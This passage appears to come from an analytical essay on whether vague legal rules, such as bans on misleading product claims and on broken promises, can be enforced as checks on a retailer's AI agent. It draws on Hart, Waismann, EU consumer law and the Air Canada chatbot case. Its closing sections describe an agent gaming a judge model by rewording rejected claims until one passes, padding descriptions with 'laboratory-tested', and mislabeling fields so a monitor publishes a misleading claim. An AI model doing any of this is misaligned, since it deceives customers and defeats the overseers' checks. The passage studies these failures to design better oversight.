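The head of finance could complete R1's formula because she could answer every open question, such as whether a voucher counts as a refund. R4 and R5 are short and clearly written, but nobody at the retailer can complete them the same way, because nobody can list in advance every sentence that will count as a promise or every product claim that will mislead.

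Suppose the agent is asked to make a coat's description more persuasive and writes "Keeps you dry in any weather." In lab tests, the coat kept out steady rain for two hours. Whether the claim is misleading depends on who reads it and what they take it to mean, and the product database contains neither fact.

### Open texture, vagueness and unlisted exceptions

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact settles whether the predicate applies. Waismann imagined finding a cat next door that later grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. The way people have used "cat" doesn't determine whether this creature is one, because nobody has ever needed to decide.

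Waismann thought even precise definitions leave such gaps. Gold has a characteristic spectrum, but someone might find a substance that passes every test for gold and also emits a new kind of radiation. The retailer could define "waterproof" by the water pressure a fabric withstands. If a supplier then offers a coat that keeps water out only while its battery is charged, the definition doesn't cover the case where the battery is flat.

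"Heavy rain" is vague because it has no sharp boundary, but the retailer can set one at, say, 10 millimetres an hour. According to Waismann, more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, since nobody can foresee every gap. Philosophers disagree about how separate the two are. Shapiro and Roberts leave open whether one is a kind of the other, while *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for treating open texture as the possibility of vagueness. The retailer can define "heavy rain" today, but it can settle the case of the battery-powered coat only after someone thinks of one. Shapiro and Roberts note that people can then easily resolve the case by deciding it either way or coining a new term.

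In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is debatable whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart calls the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. Logic can't settle a case in the penumbra, because someone must first decide whether the word fits the facts.

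In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gives two reasons why no rule can avoid such decisions. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so their aims are partly unsettled. Whoever banned vehicles from the park chose quiet over cars, but may never have considered whether quiet matters more than children's pleasure in electric toy cars.

Brand voice is especially hard to formalize because the people responsible for it have not fully decided what they want. Suppose the retailer's style guide asks for warmth and light humour, and the agent puts a joke about rain into an apology for a late coat delivery. The brand manager may reject the joke immediately, but interviewing her more carefully when she wrote the guide would not have produced that answer, because she had not decided the question before she saw the joke.

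Even a case in the core can be uncertain. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Lon Fuller's example, in reply to Hart, of a truck in perfect working order that serves as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody could tell whether the rule covers it without considering the rule's purpose.

Rules can also have exceptions that nobody can list in advance. In Hart's example, someone promises to visit a friend, but keeping the promise would mean neglecting a person who is dangerously ill. This is clearly a promise, but the illness is a good reason to break it. Suppose the retailer's agent promises a coat by Friday, and on Wednesday the manufacturer recalls it because the lining catches fire. The retailer should not send the coat. It can add "unless a recall is in force" to R4, but other exceptions will remain. Hart insists that a rule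 ending in "unless" is still a rule, but a program can't follow it as a person can without a list of the exceptions.

### What the average consumer would think

EU law gives R5 much of its meaning. Under Article 6(1) of the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), in its original text, a claim $c$ is misleading if

$$(\mathrm{false}(c) \vee \mathrm{deceives}(c)) \wedge \mathrm{listed}(c) \wedge \mathrm{affects}(c).$$

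To be misleading, the claim must contain false information or be likely to deceive the average consumer. It must also concern a listed subject, such as the product's main characteristics or price, and be likely to lead that consumer to a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made. Article 7 separately covers misleading omissions.

A program can evaluate the "and" and "or" in this formula, but not all of its predicates. Checking the claim against product data isn't enough, because the Directive covers claims that deceive "even if the information is factually correct". "Kept out two hours of rain in our laboratory" could be true and still mislead if the page suggests that the coat withstands any storm. The Directive also allows advertising exaggerations that nobody is meant to take literally, so "The last coat you'll ever need" may be lawful even if it is false.

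The Directive describes the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Under the Directive, this is not a statistical test, and courts must use their own judgment to determine the typical reaction. Even if a survey found that 30% of customers misunderstood the claim about the coat, a program could not calculate the legal answer from that figure.

When a trader aims a claim at a particular group, such as children, the benchmark becomes the average member of that group. The retailer lets its agent choose who receives a message, so the agent could make a lawful claim misleading by sending the same words to a different group, and a check on the text alone would miss this.

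The benchmark can also develop while the text of the Directive stays the same. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) analyses a 2024 judgment about an Italian bank that offered customers insurance when they signed for a loan. The Italian competition authority fined the bank 4.7 million euros because it thought the presentation led people to see the loan and the insurance as inseparable. It classed the practice as aggressive rather than misleading, but the same average-consumer benchmark applies to both.

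The EU's Court of Justice held that courts may take cognitive biases into account when they apply the average-consumer benchmark. However, a national court must establish that the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour in the specific situation, not just that a bias is possible. Hinrichs and De Hert expect courts in different countries to reach different interpretations, so the same claim by the retailer could be lawful in one market and misleading in another.

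Some duties in the Directive are more exact. An annex lists practices that are always unfair, however the average consumer would react. An offer that gives a product's characteristics and price must also include certain information, such as the trader's address and any right of withdrawal, unless the context already makes it clear. A program can check whether a page contains an address. Courts may also demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader can't supply enough. The retailer can therefore have a program require a test report for every factual claim, although someone must still judge whether the report supports it.

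### What words amount to a promise

R4 depends on recognizing promises, which can be difficult, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within days, and did not receive the reduced fare.

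Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to trust the linked page more than the chatbot. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the fare paid and the reduced rate, plus interest and fees.

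The tribunal found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation, not that it had broken a promise. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, an inaccurate or misleading statement, negligence, reasonable reliance and resulting loss. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant text. A different claim, or a defence with better evidence, might have raised the question of whether the chatbot's words were a binding promise.

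The decision does not bind European courts, but it exposes two weaknesses in a promise detector. The chatbot's answer described a procedure without using phrases such as "we promise" or "we guarantee", so a search for those phrases would miss it. Liability also depended on facts that a program reading only the agent's text cannot access, including whether Moffatt reasonably relied on the message.

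Messages from the retailer's agent could range from clear promises to doubtful ones:

| Message | Is it a promise under R4? |
|---|---|
| "Your replacement will arrive by Friday." | Yes |
| "We aim to reply within a day." | Probably not, although a customer may rely on it |
| "You shouldn't have any trouble getting a refund." | Debatable |
| "Just send it back whenever suits you." | Debatable, because it may waive the return deadline |

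Similarly, under the Directive, breaking a code of conduct that a company has signed up to can be misleading if the commitment was firm and verifiable, but not if it was aspirational. The retailer could adopt the same distinction for R4, but someone would still have to decide whether "you shouldn't have any trouble" is firm. The ledger of promises has the same weakness, because it can track only the promises that some component recognizes.

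### Whether such a rule can be an invariant

The case against treating R4 and R5 as invariants of a program runs as follows:

1. An invariant requires a predicate that is either true or false in every state the system can reach.
2. "Misleading" and "promise" have open texture, so neither their meaning nor the facts settle whether they apply to some possible messages.
3. An agent that is free to write new messages can produce some of these.
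4. Until someone with authority decides such a case, the rule gives no answer.
5. A program that answers anyway makes a decision that the rule does not contain.
6. The program therefore enforces a different rule.

The fourth premise holds even if a court later rules that a claim was misleading all along, because the program has to act before it could use that ruling. The retailer can change only the third premise. If the agent may send only messages that someone has already judged, and only in the contexts that person considered, it never reaches an undecided case. The conclusion doesn't apply to clear cases, so a program can still block "waterproof" for a coat that failed its water test.

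In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) accept that no formal system can supply the judgments that open-textured terms require, but argue that a program can check the reasoning around those judgments. They propose a system in which a language model translates legal rules into a formal language and a small program, the kernel, checks the result. For a deadline, the kernel can prove that the calculation follows from the formalized rules. For an open-textured question, it checks that the argument covers every required step in the right order and that each conclusion follows from its premises.

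Their example is a five-factor test in US constitutional law for whether an activity substantially affects interstate commerce. For each factor, the language model must record "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and write a justification. The kernel rejects an analysis that omits a factor or combines the answers incorrectly. One factor is whether the activity is economic, and the kernel cannot check whether the model's answer is correct.

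For R5, the agent could fill in a record of the intended audience, what an average member of that audience would take the claim to mean, the supporting evidence, and a value for each predicate in the Article 6 formula. A monitor would block publication if an entry was missing or the values made the formula true. "The agent publishes no claim without a complete record that clears it" is an invariant. But the agent could enter "not likely to deceive" for "Keeps you dry in any weather", and the record would pass. So the reply works for a rule about procedure, but it doesn't answer the argument about R5 itself.

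Heydari and Leowald also argue that precedents shrink the undecided area over time. They draw on John Horty's theory, in which each decision ranks the reasons for and against applying a term. Suppose a court bans a moped from the park because its dangerous speed outweighs its recreational use. A later court must ban a motorized scooter that poses the same danger. It must allow a child's tricycle if recreational use is the only reason that applies. An ambulance involves a reason that no earlier court has weighed, so the court can decide either way.

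The retailer could build precedents in the same way. If its reviewers reject "Keeps you dry in any weather" because it goes beyond the test results, they should also reject "Never lets in a drop" for the same coat. A claim about a coat made from recycled bottles raises new issues, so the earlier decision doesn't settle it.

But precedent may not close every gap. Hart points out that courts can distinguish an earlier case by finding a relevant difference, and nobody can list all such differences. Heydari and Leowald cite a case in which an appeals court relied on a precedent to decide that a dredge was not a vessel, and the US Supreme Court reversed the decision. A self-revising agent also keeps making new kinds of claims, so undecided cases may appear as fast as reviewers settle old ones. Heydari and Leowald have not yet compared their system with other legal AI, and acknowledge that its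 formal rules may misstate the law.

### Four substitutes for R5

The retailer can't enforce R5 exactly, so it has to choose a substitute that it can enforce. The table shows how four substitutes would treat "Keeps you dry in any weather", assuming the agent can't bypass the check or alter its records.

| Substitute | Result for the claim | What always holds | What the retailer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
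| Approved claims only | Blocked, because it is not on the coat's list | Every published claim is on the product's list | New wording, even when it is good |
| Human decision | Held until a reviewer decides | A named person approved every published claim | Speed and volume |
| Typed request | Sent to a reviewer if the agent labels it correctly | Every published claim has a complete request within set limits | Protection when the agent fills in a field wrongly |
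| Judge model | Published if its score is high enough | Every published claim received a passing score | Assurance that a passing claim complies |

A list of approved claims gives the firmest guarantee because a program can compare the text exactly. But the list ensures R5 only if each sentence is acceptable everywhere the agent can put it. The Directive covers a claim's overall presentation, and Hinrichs and De Hert cite earlier EU rulings that an accurate ingredients list may fail to correct a misleading picture and that undue emphasis on some facts can mislead. "Kept out two hours of steady rain" might mislead beside a photograph of a storm at sea. The retailer would therefore have to approve each sentence together with its picture and audience, which leaves the agent even less to improve.

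Hart warns that fixing a term's meaning settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". If "Machine washable" is on a coat's list of approved claims and the supplier later adds a battery, the monitor will keep allowing the claim even though it has become false. The retailer should therefore make approvals expire when the product changes.

A human reviewer can deal with new cases. After reading the laboratory report, she might change the claim to "Kept out two hours of steady rain in our tests." Her approval does not guarantee that a court will agree. Reviewers can also disagree, as the two annotators did over unclear return requests, and they can approve too readily when there is a lot to read. Her decision is still valuable because someone accountable has made the choice the rule left open, and the retailer can use it as a precedent.

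A typed request is a structured form that specifies when the agent may act and when it must ask. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes that these requests define the task, the acceptable evidence, the permitted method, and who has authority to act. In the paper's example, an agent may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200. It must ask if the meeting time is missing, and it must escalate an international trip to a person.

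The retailer's request for a product claim might look like this:

| Field | Content | If the content is missing or outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Product and audience | The coat, adults who hike | Ask the marketing team |
| Type of claim | A measured property | Escalate comparisons, health claims and unknown types |
| Evidence | A current laboratory report | Publish nothing |
| Scope | No broader than the test conditions | Escalate to a reviewer |

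The claim "any weather" is broader than the test conditions of two hours of steady rain, so the request should go to a reviewer. A program can reliably detect a blank field, but it relies on whoever judges the claim's scope. If the agent mislabels the claim as within the test conditions, the monitor will publish it.

Armesto and Kolb also let the required confidence rise with the seriousness of the action. A claim about a coat's colour might need 90% confidence and one about fire safety 99.9%. But if a language model estimates the confidence, its errors affect this check too. They propose measuring what share of escalations were necessary and what share of the necessary escalations the agent made. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims need a reviewer, and the agent escalates 60 claims, including 40 of the 50. Two-thirds of its escalations were necessary, but it published ten claims that a person should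 have reviewed. Armesto and Kolb, executives at a company that develops agent systems, offer a framework and report no experiments.

Typed requests work better for R4 when the agent makes a dated promise. The agent could submit the order, the action and the due date, and software would fill in a template sentence and add the promise to the ledger. The retailer would still need a judge or a reviewer to check the rest of the message for promises.

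### How far to trust a judge model

In seconds, a judge model can assess wording that isn't on any list, but existing evidence suggests treating its verdicts with caution. DriftBench's main judge was more lenient than human raters, and the model used in Monty to compare formulas with the original statements did only somewhat better than guessing. We can't infer an error rate for product claims from either result.

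The retailer can test its own judge by having reviewers label claims without seeing the judge's scores. It should measure the share of misleading claims that the judge catches rather than overall agreement. If 5% of claims are misleading, a judge that passes everything still matches accurate reviewers' labels 95% of the time. Measuring the share caught requires many misleading examples. If the judge catches 18 of 20, the true share could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%.

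These measurements can become too optimistic once the agent starts to optimize its drafts against the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 5% of misleading claims, and the agent keeps rewording a rejected claim without making it more accurate. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. It only has to keep trying until a draft passes.

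A similar effect occurs when the agent picks the draft with the highest score. Let the score be $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is how well the draft really complies and $E$ is the judge's error. If $Q$ and $E$ vary independently across drafts and follow normal distributions, the share of a higher score that reflects better compliance is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of $Q$ and $E$. When the variances are equal, a draft that scores 20 points above average is really only about 10 points better. If the agent has already removed the obvious faults, its drafts may differ little in compliance. With $\sigma_E^2$ nine times as large as $\sigma_Q^2$, the real improvement is only 2 points.

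Compliance can even fall as the score rises. If the judge gives higher scores to claims that mention laboratory tests, the agent may learn to add "laboratory-tested" to every description. Customers may then put more trust in "Keeps you dry in any weather", although the test covered only two hours of steady rain.

Heydari and Leowald likewise warn that a capable model learns to satisfy its judge instead of the underlying standard, but they don't measure the effect. Indirect evidence comes from CAPO's failures with noisy cost estimates and from the growing toxicity of the tweets that GPT-4 rewrote for engagement. Both results make the danger plausible, but neither experiment optimized product claims against a fixed judge of misleading content, so they don't show how large the danger would be for R5.

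Heydari and Leowald propose training models on the kernel's verdicts instead of a judge's, and describe those verdicts as a reward that a model can't game. This is convincing for a deadline calculation, as long as the formal rule is correct. For an open-textured question, the kernel certifies only the structure of the argument, so a model could earn the reward with a complete, well-ordered record that contains a wrong judgment about the average consumer.

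The retailer can reduce the problem by limiting retries, for example by sending a claim to a human reviewer after two rejections. It should also have reviewers label a fresh random sample of published claims after each round of revision, and keep those labels from the agent. If the judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 95% while the reviewers' pass rate stays at 80%, the agent has probably learned to pass the judge's check without complying better with R5.
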